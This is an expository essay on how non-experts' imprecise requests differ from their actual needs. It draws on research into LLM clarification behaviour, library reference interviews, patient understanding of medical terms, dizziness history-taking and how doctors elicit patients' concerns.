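# Working out what a non-expert needs when the request is imprecise

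## How a request can differ from the need behind it

People who ask for help in a field they do not know often leave out the fact that matters most, or describe the wrong problem. Someone might write to a chatbot, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", without mentioning that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin injection. The request is the words a person uses to ask, and the need is what would help them, given their situation and goals. Librarians, doctors and support desks have dealt with the difference for decades. Chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to text, now receive the same kind of request.

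In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested medical advice chatbots with an invented patient whose opening message leaves out details that emerge only later. The vomiting began last night, little stays down, and the patient feels thirsty and tired. The patient has a "sugar problem" and skipped a "shot" because they weren't eating. By the last message, their breathing is "kinda weird", their belly hurts, and they plan to go to sleep. These details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a body short of insulin builds up acid in the blood. Rest and small sips of water would be ordinary advice for the opening message, but following it could dangerously delay this patient's treatment.

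### Four gaps in one message

Part of the gap between the request and the need is vocabulary. The patient writes "sugar problem" for diabetes and "shot" for insulin. Lacking the medical terms probably does the least harm here, since a clinician can translate these phrases immediately, and so could the models that Hua and colleagues tested. Knowing the right words is one part of health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information and services.

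The missing fact is more serious. The patient knows about the diabetes and the skipped injection but does not know that either is related to vomiting. Hua and colleagues point out that the decisive fact could just as easily be a medicine, a recent operation, a journey or a pregnancy. A person can supply any of these in a few seconds if asked.

The patient's opening message also doesn't state a goal or ask a question. The patient may want relief from nausea, a judgement on whether this is serious, or reassurance that it is fine to go to bed. Only the plan to sleep reveals that the patient is deciding whether to stay at home, and the answer has to help with that decision.

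Finally, "maybe food poisoning" is the wrong explanation for the symptoms, and it affects what the patient thinks is worth reporting. Last night's dinner seems relevant and insulin does not, which may be part of why the patient didn't mention insulin. The reasoning behind the skipped injection, "no food, so no insulin", also sounds sensible to a layperson, and a safe reply would have to contradict it.

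There is some evidence that such gaps do different kinds of damage. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on instructions whose goal, context or constraints are missing or vague. When the goal was unclear, the agents' completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because many paused to request information. Unclear context made them process about 66,600 more tokens (fragments of words) per task without succeeding more often. When a constraint was absent, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every finished run violated the constraint. These are not medical conversations, but the last result resembles the patient's case because the work looks complete and nothing in the exchange shows that anything is missing.

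### Underspecified, ambiguous and misframed requests

Researchers who study language models mostly classify whole requests. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but leaves out facts needed to solve it. An ambiguous request can be read as posing two or more different problems. A misframed request rests on a mistaken idea of what the problem is.

*QuestBench* (2025) defines the difference between underspecification and ambiguity precisely enough to test it. An example of an underspecified question is how many eggs Janet has left after eating one. Everyone reads it the same way, as y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, but it has no answer until someone supplies x₀, the number she started with. With an ambiguous request, the problem arises earlier, because the reader can translate the words into variables and equations in more than one way. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks for agents,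 adds that an ambiguous request, unlike an underspecified one, may have a complete answer under each reading.

A request may lack several facts at once. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem by its variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known and a target Y. A state is feasible if it fits the constraints and the known values. If Y has the same value in every feasible state, the request already has an answer. If Y can still vary, the request is underspecified, and its degree k is the smallest number of further facts that would settle Y whatever their values. Suppose an unknown animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Then k is 3, because identifying the animal may require knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. Fewer facts may be enough, since an animal with gills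 must be the shark.

Judging how urgently the vomiting patient needs care requires a lot of information that the request leaves out. The safe reply that Hua and colleagues describe covers about fourteen points, including insulin use, blood glucose and whether anyone is there to help. That is too many questions to ask someone one after another while they are vomiting. Many omissions also turn out not to matter. *LHAW* calls missing information "outcome-critical" only if agents consistently fail without it, and finds by trial which omissions are benign.

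Papers use the term "underspecification" differently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) includes ambiguous words and references, and its title is a fair example, since more than one competition goes by that name. A narrower sense that excludes ambiguity is more useful for choosing a reply, because an underspecified request then needs a missing fact, while an ambiguous one needs a choice between readings.

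Neither definition covers the misframed request, which can be clearly worded and factually complete, yet a correct answer to it can leave the person no better off. In the notation above, the person has named the wrong target, and filling in the variables will not reveal that. For *Right answers to wrong questions* (2025), Kilian, Elsweiler and Ruthven interviewed information clerks and found requests like this, which were well formed and seemed reasonable. They note that earlier research had concentrated on visibly unclear requests. In a short article of the same title (2025), Kilian suggests asking what the person is trying to achieve, even when the question is perfectly clear.

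Programmers call one version of this the XY problem, in which a person asks about an attempted solution, X, when the real problem is Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder car stereo because the engine is making a terrifying rattle. In a typical computing case, a user asks for help getting a command to extract the last three characters of a filename, but wants the file extension. The request is clear and complete, so an expert can answer it exactly, and the command will work until it reaches a file that ends in ".jpeg".

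For *XYBench*, Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected threads from Stack Overflow and its sister sites in which somebody had mentioned the XY problem, where a person asks about their attempted solution instead of the underlying problem. Depending on the source, 43% to 59% of the misconceptions were fixation on a wrong approach, 25% to 32% came from not knowing a necessary concept, and 10% to 16% were false beliefs about how something works. If that holds more widely, checking for false statements will miss most misframed requests, because the person has asserted nothing untrue. However, the threads are mainly about programming, and they cannot show how common misframing is among requests in general.

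Even when a member of an expert community has raised the XY problem, the person asking sometimes just wants what they asked for. In the same work, the researchers gave GPT-5 each request together with the presumed underlying goal and had it choose between a literal answer and a redirection. It chose the literal answer in 253 of 1,994 threads, about one in eight, and human checkers agreed with 93% of a sample of its decisions.

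Suppose a tenant asks which cleaner will remove black mould that keeps returning to a bedroom wall. The request is complete as a question about cleaning, but it is misframed if the damp comes from a leak that the landlord has a legal duty to repair. In that case, the tenant does not know that the law is relevant. The legal question is also heavily underspecified, because the answer may depend on where the tenant lives, what the tenancy agreement says and whether the landlord knows about the damp. An assistant that looked for missing details without first checking the framing would ask about the paint instead. But the request may also match the need, since the tenant may have already written to the landlord and want a clean wall before visitors arrive on Saturday.

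The vomiting message is harder to classify than either of these. If the person is asking how urgently they need care, the message is underspecified, and their diabetes is one of the missing facts. If they are asking how to get over food poisoning at home, it is misframed, because their diabetes makes that the wrong question. It is also ambiguous, since the words allow both readings. A single request can therefore fail in several of the ways these labels describe. The choice of reading matters in practice because questions about food will improve an answer on food poisoning but never bring up the insulin.

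### Taylor's four levels

Librarians met this difficulty long before software did. The information scientist Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), described four levels through which a need passes on its way to the enquiry desk:

- The visceral need is an actual but unexpressed need for information, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction.
- The conscious need is a description in the person's own mind, probably ambiguous and rambling.
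- The formalized need is a reasoned statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The compromised need is the question as put to the library, recast to suit what the person expects its files to deliver.

Before searching, the librarian works back with the enquirer from the compromised question to the formalized need, and sometimes to the conscious need. Librarians told Taylor that a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* had grown into a company proposal on commercial aviation, and that a query about whether a certain place existed had become a search on rat repellents. People can often explain why they want information even when they cannot define what they want. Taylor thought the enquirer's purpose was probably the most critical of the five kinds of information that librarians tried to obtain.

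This fits the filename and the mould well, but the vomiting message less well. In the first two cases, both people could state their purpose if asked, but they have cut it down to something that looks answerable. The patient doesn't have to fit the question to a catalogue in a chat window, and the message reads more like a conscious need typed out unchanged than like a compromise. Asking why the patient wants to know would also achieve little, because the purpose is already clear and the answer wouldn't reveal the diabetes.

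Taylor's evidence has limits too. He interviewed only special librarians and information specialists, and in the full report of 1967 he thanks staff at Bell Laboratories, the RAND Corporation and TRW Systems, among others. He chose this group because their enquirers were highly motivated, critical and had some idea of what would count as an answer. These enquirers often knew their subject better than the librarian did, whereas a patient or tenant who consults a chatbot is in the opposite position. Pikas (2007) also observes, in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, that the four levels did not come from the interviews. Taylor had set them out in earlier work and credited them partly to another author. They are best treated as a helpful way to describe enquiries, with no measurements behind them.

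### Belkin's anomalous state of knowledge

Taylor's librarian assumes that a better-formed question exists and that conversation can recover it, but Nicholas Belkin doubted that one usually exists. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) begin with a person who faces a problem and recognises that they don't know enough to solve it. They call this an anomalous state of knowledge, or ASK. To specify what would resolve it, the person would need some of the knowledge they lack, so it is generally unrealistic to demand a precise request.

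They were criticizing the search systems of the day, which looked for the document most similar to the query. They argued that a query comes from what the user does not know, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble a document, which records what its author knows. They said a system should instead invite people to describe their problem and then refine its response over several exchanges. Chat models do not search by similarity, but the point about specification does not depend on the search method.

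To test the idea, Belkin and colleagues recorded 27 interviews, 23 with users of a University of London search service and four with master's students, and added eight written queries. They asked one open question about the person's research, the problem behind the search and the information the person hoped to find. They judged that ordinary matching would have been appropriate in only two of the 35 cases. The participants were academics, clinicians and research students who had come for help with a search. The researchers accept that people can sometimes specify exactly what they need.

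The argument applies best to someone who senses a gap in their knowledge but cannot describe it, such as a tenant who writes "something is wrong with my flat and I don't know who is supposed to deal with it". The tenant who asks for a mould cleaner has noticed no gap, or a much smaller one. Misframed requests in general fall outside the theory because the person does not notice the real gap.

The vomiting patient also falls partly outside it. This patient knows the decisive fact but doesn't know it is relevant. The case is easier than Belkin's in one respect, because the patient could immediately answer a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. But the assistant has to know that the question is worth asking.

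### Asking, inferring and answering broadly

An assistant can respond to such a request in three basic ways. It can ask a clarifying question, either to choose between readings or to get a missing fact. It can answer on a working assumption, which is a guess about the person's meaning or situation. Or it can give a broad answer that covers several readings or conditions. For the vomiting message, the assistant might ask about long-term conditions, assume a stomach infection, or give advice for an infection and say when it does not apply.

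An assistant can fill a gap in a request without showing that it has noticed one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts AI research agents' replies to underspecified queries into "unaware", "assume" and "ask", and "unaware" was the most common category for every agent. The difference between "unaware" and "assume" matters because readers may never notice an assumption they could correct unless the reply states it.

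A single reply can also combine these responses. When Hua and colleagues typed the patient's opening message into ChatGPT in July 2026, it assumed a stomach illness and gave advice on fluids and bland food. It then listed circumstances that called for urgent care the same day, including significant underlying medical conditions, and ended with four questions, one of them about such conditions. A patient who read that far and considered diabetes significant would have received the right instruction. Hua and colleagues worry that a sick person might stop after the opening paragraphs, satisfied that they had gastroenteritis.

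The way developers train chat models may favour replies that begin with advice. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then train it on examples of good replies. Next, people compare alternative replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer, and they adjust the chat model so that its replies score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now supplement with ratings from other models and with tasks that a computer can check. Raters typically judge the text of a reply and never learn what happened to the sender. Someone who rates replies to "maybe food poisoning" cannot know about the insulin, and could reasonably prefer a full page of advice to a short question. Wu and colleagues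 hold that RLHF rewards agreement with the user, and Yerukola and colleagues hold that preference data reward compliance with the literal request. Both were explaining what they observed in finished models, and neither compared models trained with and without such ratings.

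## Medical words that patients and professionals use differently

The vomiting patient's "sugar problem" was easy to translate because it has only one likely medical meaning. Other words cause more trouble because a patient and a clinician may use different terms for the same thing, or may mean different things by the same word without either of them noticing.

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, collected the terms that people spontaneously used for things in five areas where computers might serve them. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18 and lists words people might try when they want to get rid of a file, including "remove", "erase", "kill" and "trash". If a system accepts only the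 word its designer chose, most newcomers will guess wrong, and Furnas and colleagues put the failure rate at 80% to 90%.

Even the same person often uses different words for the same thing. In one of the group's experiments, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for a typist correcting marked-up pages. Pairs of students used the same main verb for a given correction about 8% of the time. Each kind of correction came up twice, and students repeated their own verb in only 34% of cases.

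A system that accepts synonyms still has to work out what each one means. According to Brennan, the 1987 experiments also showed that in a program with 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time. Longer descriptions work much better. When students described common objects in about eight words each, without naming them, other people guessed over 80% of the objects correctly. A language model reads whole messages, so it probably avoids most of the problems of single-word systems, but the word "dizzy" alone still doesn't show which of several sensations the writer means.

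Conversation reduces the variation. Brennan found that two people who repeatedly discuss the same object come to use the same terms for it, and that people do this with computers too. In experiments with a simulated database system, some users asked about a "college" and the system replied, "by college, do you mean school?" Users who typed their questions adopted the system's word 94% of the time after such a correction, and 37% of the time when the system simply used its own word in the answer.

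This is convenient for a database, but it could mislead a clinician. A patient who learns the word "vertigo" from a doctor or a chatbot may still use it to mean light-headedness, and because both use the same word, it would be harder to notice that they mean different things.

### Health literacy

Besides vocabulary, health literacy includes following a dosing schedule and knowing which service to contact. The US government's Healthy People 2030 programme distinguishes personal health literacy, a person's own abilities, from organisational health literacy, the degree to which an organisation equitably enables people to find, understand and use what they need to make decisions about health. By the organisational standard, a hospital letter is badly written if most recipients misread it.

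Population surveys mostly measure personal health literacy. The European Health Literacy Survey of 2019 to 2021 asked people in 17 countries how easy or difficult they found tasks such as understanding what a doctor tells them. Nearly half had limited health literacy on this measure. The 2003 US National Assessment of Adult Literacy instead tested adults on health-related texts, forms and figures. It placed 36% of them at its "basic" level or below and 12% at "proficient".

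These percentages are not comparable. The European survey recorded how difficult people think things are, so it would miss someone who confidently misunderstands a leaflet. The American test would detect that misunderstanding, but it is over two decades old and mainly covers written material. Neither measures whether people can give a usable account of their own symptoms, which is what an assistant needs when it asks them a question.

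Clinicians often cannot tell who has misunderstood, since patients may nod along or be too embarrassed to ask. Those who follow the "universal precautions" approach therefore assume that anyone may misunderstand. They use plain language with every patient and check understanding, for instance by asking patients to repeat the explanation in their own words (teach-back). The name comes from infection control, where staff treat all blood as potentially infectious because they cannot see which samples are. The approach takes some extra time, and patients occasionally get an explanation they didn't need.

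The same rule should arguably apply to chatbots, which usually have only the wording of a message to go on. General education is a poor guide to whether someone will understand a particular medical phrase, so a fluent, well-spelled message is not a good reason to reply in technical terms.

### Common phrases with a second meaning

Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for this in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*. They surveyed 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair about 13 phrases that clinicians might say or write. For some phrases, people chose an answer, such as whether the phrase meant good or bad news. For others, they explained the meaning in their own words, and two researchers judged whether they were right.

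| Phrase | What the clinician means | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are "negative" | No cancer found | 96% |
| The chest X-ray was "unremarkable" | Good news | 80% |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | Bad news | 79% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| The neurological exam is "grossly intact" | Good news | 41% |
| There were "bugs in your urine" | A urinary tract infection | 29% |
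| The X-ray findings were "quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 21% |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
| An "occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

Several of the phrases mean the opposite in medicine of what they mean in everyday speech. "Progress" and "impressive" usually describe something good, but in medicine they can describe something bad. More people connected "occult infection" with a curse than understood it. A phrase like this may do more harm than an unfamiliar abbreviation, because someone who doesn't recognize an abbreviation has a reason to ask. Still, in general, the more confident people were in an answer, the more likely it was to be right.

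Plainer wording helped in both pairs of phrases that Gotlieb and colleagues compared. Only 11% of people understood the instruction "NPO", an abbreviation of the Latin for "nothing by mouth", while 75% understood the English version. For a blood test result, 87% understood "your blood culture was negative" and 97% understood a statement that there was no infection. A quarter of people still misunderstood "nothing by mouth", even though it is made up of ordinary English words.

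About 65% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the US population, so the public as a whole might do worse, but education made a statistically significant difference for only two phrases, "nothing by mouth" and "unremarkable". People also read or heard each phrase in isolation, without a clinician's tone of voice or a chance to ask what it meant, which probably made the phrases harder to understand than they would be in a real appointment.

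People may understand medical words better as those words enter public life. In a British survey of 105 adults, only 52% knew that a progressing tumour was bad news, and 43% understood what "positive nodes" meant. About two decades later, Gotlieb and colleagues found better understanding of both, and they suggest that Covid testing taught people the medical sense of "positive" and "negative". That is plausible for the nodes, but it doesn't explain the similar gain for "progressing", and the two samples came from different countries.

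Most of these phrases are statements from clinicians to patients, but "Have you been febrile?" is a question. Someone with a high temperature might answer "no" because they don't know the word, and a doctor or chatbot would then wrongly record that they had no fever. Asking about a fever or a high temperature solves this. The solution is less obvious when the question already uses everyday words and the patient still can't answer it reliably.

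### "What do you mean by dizzy?"

Dizziness is the best-studied example. It is a common reason for emergency department visits, and its cause may be anything from a treatable inner-ear disorder to a stroke. Tarnutzer, Koohi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient*, report that about 3% to 5% of acutely dizzy emergency patients have had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked blood vessel). When a stroke in the back of the brain causes sudden dizziness, emergency departments appear to miss it about 35% of the time.

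The traditional approach begins by asking patients what the dizziness feels like, and sorts the answers into four types:

- Vertigo, a false sense of spinning or motion, suggests a problem in the vestibular system, which governs balance and includes part of the inner ear.
- Presyncope, the feeling of being about to faint, suggests a problem with the heart or circulation.
- Unsteadiness suggests a neurological problem.
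- Anything vaguer suggests a psychiatric or metabolic cause.

The scheme is still popular. Tarnutzer and colleagues cite a finding that 92% of Swiss primary care doctors consider it important to ask about the type of dizziness. The scheme works only if patients can say which type they have and the type indicates the cause.

Newman-Toker, Cannon and colleagues (2007), in *Imprecision in patient reports of dizziness symptom quality*, tested how reliably patients can describe the type of dizziness they feel. Over eight weeks in 2005, they interviewed patients at two urban emergency departments, leaving out those who were too sick to talk or might have endangered the interviewer. Of 1,342 people screened, 872 had felt dizzy, light-headed or off-balance in the past week or had been bothered by such feelings before. The interviewers asked patients to describe the sensation in their own words, choose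 from a list that allowed several answers, pick the single best descriptor, and answer direct questions about particular sensations. They later repeated questions to see whether the answers stayed the same.

Patients often described their dizziness inconsistently. Their open descriptions were frequently vague or circular. When given a list of types, 62% selected more than one, and 54% failed to select a type they had mentioned in their own words. When asked again about six minutes later, 52% chose a different "best" descriptor. Among 218 patients who had not identified vertigo, spinning or motion in the first three question formats, 70% said yes when asked directly about spinning or motion.

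The 52% figure may be due to the question as much as to the patients, so it does not mean that half of them were confused. Someone who feels both faint and unsteady has two true answers to a question that allows only one, and may give a different one each time. The direct question may also have led some people to agree with a suggestion. Dizziness was part of the reason for the visit in only 44% of cases, so many patients were describing something minor or past. These explanations do not make the answers any more useful for diagnosis.

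The same patients gave clear, consistent and reliable accounts of when their dizziness happened, how long it lasted and what triggered it, but they could not reliably sort the feeling into a category. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study because it makes illness, stress or poor health literacy unlikely to explain the whole problem.

Tarnutzer and colleagues note that health professionals also define vertigo, dizziness and unsteadiness inconsistently. Pyykkö, Vetkas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Association of Head Injury, Neck Injury or Acoustic Trauma* that Finnish has no definitive distinction between "vertigo" and "dizziness". They classified their patients' complaints by timing and triggers instead. A chatbot that translated the standard English question into Finnish might produce a fluent sentence that nobody could answer as intended.

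### Asking about timing and triggers

The newer approach starts with what patients can report. *Consensus paper on the management of acute isolated vertigo* recommends asking whether symptoms followed a head movement, such as getting up or going to bed, or came on suddenly without an identifiable trigger. It also recommends asking whether they last seconds, minutes, hours or days, whether they are still going on, and whether the patient has other symptoms, such as a headache, double vision or chest pain.

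Patients need different examinations depending on the timing and triggers of their dizziness. If a patient says that the room spins for twenty seconds whenever they roll over in bed, and that they feel fine in between, this suggests benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (BPPV), an inner-ear disorder in which certain head positions set off short attacks. Tarnutzer and colleagues describe short, triggered spells as the most reliable predictor of BPPV, even though patients vary a lot in the type of dizziness they report. Another patient may say that the dizziness began this morning without a trigger and has not stopped. The clinician's main task is then to tell a stroke from a disorder of the balance nerve, which requires an examination, particularly of the eye movements, as well as the patient's description.

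A good question has to be one the patient can answer, and the answer has to help tell the likely causes apart. "Does moving your head make it worse?" is easy to answer, but both patients might say yes. Movement starts the dizziness in BPPV, whereas in the second patient it aggravates dizziness that is already there. Tarnutzer and colleagues list confusing these two patterns as a diagnostic error that can cause a doctor to miss a stroke. "Does it stop completely when you keep still?" would probably distinguish the two patients better.

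*Development and validation of the dizziness symptoms questionnaire in Thai-outpatients* (Suvanich, Chatchawan and colleagues, 2021) turned the approach into 20 yes-or-no questions about timing, triggers and associated symptoms. An interviewer asked each patient between three and ten of them, depending on the earlier answers, and could read out an explanation if a question was unclear. None of the questions asked what the dizziness felt like. Of 150 patients, 121 came back for a second interview, on average about 25 days after the first. The questionnaire gave the same diagnostic category both times in 77.7% of cases.

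That is encouraging after the six-minute result, but one figure measures the stability of a single answer and the other measures the stability of a category derived from several answers. Stable answers can also be wrong. The Thai questionnaire agreed with the specialists' eventual diagnosis in only 64% of cases, and the researchers recommend it for screening, with further tests to settle the diagnosis.

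*GRACE-3*, a guideline from the US Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, now supports the shift to timing and triggers, describing this approach as more useful than one based on what dizziness feels like. But a 2026 review, *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*, cautions that such guidelines rest on expert consensus rather than randomised evidence. The review still regards patients' descriptions of the type of dizziness as unreliable for diagnosis.

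Patients' accounts of timing can be unreliable because they depend on memory. *A Guide to Patients with Acute Transient Vestibular Symptoms* (Tarnutzer, Lima Neto and Kaski, 2026) describes recall bias as one of the main difficulties when the symptoms have already passed. Someone who was frightened by an attack last week may not know whether it lasted two minutes or ten. An assistant could ask what the person was doing when the attack started and ended, since a television programme or bus journey may be easier to remember than a number of minutes.

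The type of dizziness may also carry some information. *Prediction of a time-sensitive condition among patients with dizziness* covers 1,536 patients whom ambulance crews in the Gothenburg area assessed for dizziness in 2016. Ninety-six of them had a time-sensitive condition, usually a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). Patients with rotatory (spinning) dizziness were less likely to have such a condition. This conflicts with evidence cited by Tarnutzer and colleagues that vertigo and other types of dizziness predict stroke equally well. Perhaps patients' answers, though unreliable, still slightly predict risk across a large group. But it would be unwise to reassure an individual patient because of an answer they might change six minutes later.

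### Questions that people can answer

The dizziness research suggests that a question helps only if the person can answer it reliably. Suppose 5 in 100 dizzy patients are having a stroke, and their answers to some question are no better than coin tosses. Then about 5 in 100 will be having a stroke whether they answer yes or no. The question takes up the patient's time without changing the estimate, and it may mislead a doctor or chatbot that takes the answer at face value.

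Emergency call handlers face this problem with the word "breathing". A person whose heart has stopped may keep gasping for several minutes, which clinicians call agonal breathing. A caller who sees the chest move can truthfully say yes to "Is he breathing?", and the call handler may then miss the cardiac arrest and delay instructions for chest compressions. Call handlers therefore commonly ask whether the person is breathing normally. The extra word gives the caller a reason to mention occasional gasps, which are a kind of breathing but plainly not normal.

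A frightened relative who is asked whether someone is breathing "normally" still has to make a clinical judgement, and many callers will never have watched an unconscious person breathe. If there is doubt, some call handlers ask the caller to say "now" each time the person takes a breath, and listen to the gaps. The caller only reports what they see, and the handler, who knows what the gaps mean, decides whether the breathing is normal. Similarly, a patient can say whether they get dizzy when rolling over in bed, and the clinician can work out what that means.

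A small study by Kwong and Pimlott (2005), *Assessment of dizziness among older patients at a family practice clinic*, suggests that assistants should still invite open descriptions rather than ask only specific questions. They reviewed 50 randomly chosen records of dizzy patients aged 65 or over at a Toronto clinic. Of the 22 patients whose symptoms the doctor had recorded in the patient's own words, 18 (82%) had a diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 28 (32%).

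Kwong and Pimlott suggest that letting patients use their own words may help doctors reach a diagnosis, but there are other possible explanations for this result. Thorough doctors may be more likely both to quote their patients and to reach a diagnosis. A doctor who has recognised a condition may also be more inclined to write down the phrase that pointed to it. The researchers counted diagnoses without checking whether they were correct, and acknowledge that 50 records is a small sample for a complicated problem.

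Even so, the finding is compatible with the emergency department study. Patients' own words were a poor basis for choosing one of four types of dizziness, but an open description can contain much more than a type. "I come over funny when I get out of the bath" is vague about the sensation but identifies a trigger. In the Toronto records, 70% of patients had a precipitating factor, most often a change of posture, and 30% had more than one type of dizziness. If a doctor records only "lightheadedness", people who read the notes later won't know about the bath and can't reconsider the label.

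Only the patient can say how bad a pain is, whether a headache is unlike their usual ones, or whether they feel able to manage alone tonight. Their answers may vary from one hour to the next, possibly because how they feel has changed, but they are still the best evidence available. An assistant can make these questions easier by asking for a comparison or a consequence, such as whether the pain woke them up or stopped them from walking. It should not replace the answer with a medical term the patient never used.

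The same reasoning applies to the vomiting patient. ChatGPT's reply to the opening message mentioned significant underlying medical conditions, so the patient has to decide whether a "sugar problem" is a medical condition and whether it is significant. The question "Do you take any medicines or injections, and have you missed any?" is easier to answer because the patient only has to remember the shot.

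## How clinicians draw out a concern and check understanding

A doctor meeting the vomiting patient for the first time has no particular reason to suspect a missed insulin injection. The injection would probably come up anyway, because doctors learn to ask about existing illnesses and regular medicines whatever the complaint. These questions are part of history-taking, the interview in which a clinician turns a patient's account into a problem they can describe and investigate. The interview has to let patients say what worries them and also cover facts they would not think to mention.

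### The stages of a medical interview

Clinicians usually begin with an open invitation, and its wording affects how much patients say. Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, reviewed 177 studies that used conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. In American consultations, patients gave longer accounts after a general question, such as "What can I do for you today?", than after one that assumed the problem, such as "Sore throat, huh?" They also rated the doctor's communication more highly after the general question. Korean doctors most often asked where it hurt, and their patients gave shorter accounts.

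Next, the clinician lets the patient talk, saying little more than "uh-huh". *Can teaching agenda-setting skills to physicians improve clinical interaction quality?* records mixed reactions from doctors who had taken a course in these techniques. Some thought the techniques made it harder to finish visits on time, but one said that a very important aspect of a patient's problem had emerged "only after the third 'uh-huh'".

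Textbooks advise doctors to ask what else the patient wants to discuss before exploring the first complaint. Otherwise a doctor may spend most of the appointment on a sore knee and hear about chest pain only as the patient is leaving.

The clinician then asks narrower questions, moving from "Tell me more about the leg pain", which lets the patient choose what to describe, to "When does the pain come on?", which needs only one fact in reply. The clinician also covers standard topics such as past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family history and circumstances at home. The vomiting patient would mention the "sugar problem" here, if not before. The main advantage of this routine is that the doctor will ask about regular medicines even without having thought of diabetic ketoacidosis.

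Finally, the clinician summarises the account and asks whether anything is wrong or missing. Barnes and Woods warn that summaries, although widely recommended, can stop patients from saying more. A summary such as "So, the penicillin, one pill four times a day" prompts the patient to say yes and signals that the visit is ending. A summary works better as a check if the clinician pauses afterwards and seems willing to hear a correction.

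Few real consultations keep to this order. Some experienced doctors ask about one complaint, then return to "Anything else?" before moving on to detailed questions. This gives patients several chances to remember other concerns.

### How far a history goes towards a diagnosis

Medical students often hear that a careful history leads to the diagnosis 80% of the time. The figure appears to come from Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*. For four months, doctors at a weekly general medical clinic used a form to record the general practitioner's diagnosis from each new patient's referral letter, then their own diagnosis after taking the history and again after examining the patient. They could list up to three possibilities and divided ten points of confidence between them, for example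 six for angina and four for a hiatus hernia. Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis in the patient's records.

In 66 of 80 patients, the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history matched the one the clinic finally accepted. The physical examination helped with the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests helped in another seven. When the history was unhelpful, the later steps often failed too. In eight patients, the doctor had little or no idea of the cause after the interview. Examination led to a diagnosis in two of them and tests in one, but two months later nobody had found a definite physical cause in the other five.

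The result depends heavily on the setting. *a is for aphorism*, a short critique of the saying, points out that 37 of the 80 final diagnoses matched the referring doctor's, so one might equally say that half the diagnosis is in the referral letter. The patients had already seen a doctor, and their illnesses had had time to develop. Hampton and colleagues also excluded 40 patients referred with high blood pressure, because a physical measurement had already established that diagnosis. The accepted diagnosis came from the clinic's own records, so an early mistake that nobody noticed would have counted as a correct diagnosis.

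Still, the history clearly added to the letters, because it led the clinic doctors to a different diagnosis from the referring doctor's in 34 patients, including 13 whose original diagnosis they thought was wrong. Later work has produced similar totals. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) followed 100 patients in India, and the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of the 98 who were eventually diagnosed.

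Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their findings outside clinics like theirs, particularly to emergencies, where physical signs may matter most. A chatbot has no referral letter and can't see whether a user is breathing fast. The user may also be at an earlier stage of illness than the patients in the study.

The doctors' predictions about treatment are also relevant to chatbots, whose users often need to know what to do more than what their illness is called. After taking the history, the doctors correctly predicted the diagnosis in 66 of the 80 cases. They correctly predicted how the clinic would be managing the patient two months later in 60, so a correct diagnosis did not always tell them what the treatment would be.

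### How soon doctors interrupt

A medical history depends on what the patient gets to say, and several studies have timed how long patients speak before the doctor interrupts. In *The Effect of Physician Behavior on the Collection of Data*, Beckman and Frankel (1984) recorded 74 visits and found that doctors interrupted after an average of 18 seconds. Patients completed their opening statement in 23% of the visits. Only one of 52 interrupted patients went on to finish listing their concerns. However, most of the doctors were still in training, and all worked at one inner-city practice.

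Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999), in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda*, repeated the analysis with 264 visits to 29 experienced family doctors in the United States and Canada. The doctors asked for the patient's concerns in 75% of visits, and patients finished stating them in 28%. On average, the doctor stepped in after 23 seconds. Nine of the doctors had extra training in communication and counselling, and their patients finished in 44% of visits, compared with 22% for the other doctors' patients.

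Singh Ospina and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, found an even shorter time before interruption in a study of 112 recorded consultations, some of them with specialists. Clinicians asked about the patient's agenda in only 40 and interrupted 27 of those patients, after a median of 11 seconds. Doctors haven't necessarily become less patient since 1984. The 1984 figure was an average, which a few long statements raise much more than they raise a median, and the mix of clinics was different.

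Marvel and colleagues preferred to call these events "redirections", because the doctor did not have to talk over anyone. They counted any remark that steered the conversation towards one topic before the patient had finished listing concerns. "That sounds serious" would count, and so would "Tell me more about your pain", which most patients would take as encouragement. Closed questions redirected the patient in 75 visits, statements in 37, and requests like "Tell me more about your pain" in only one.

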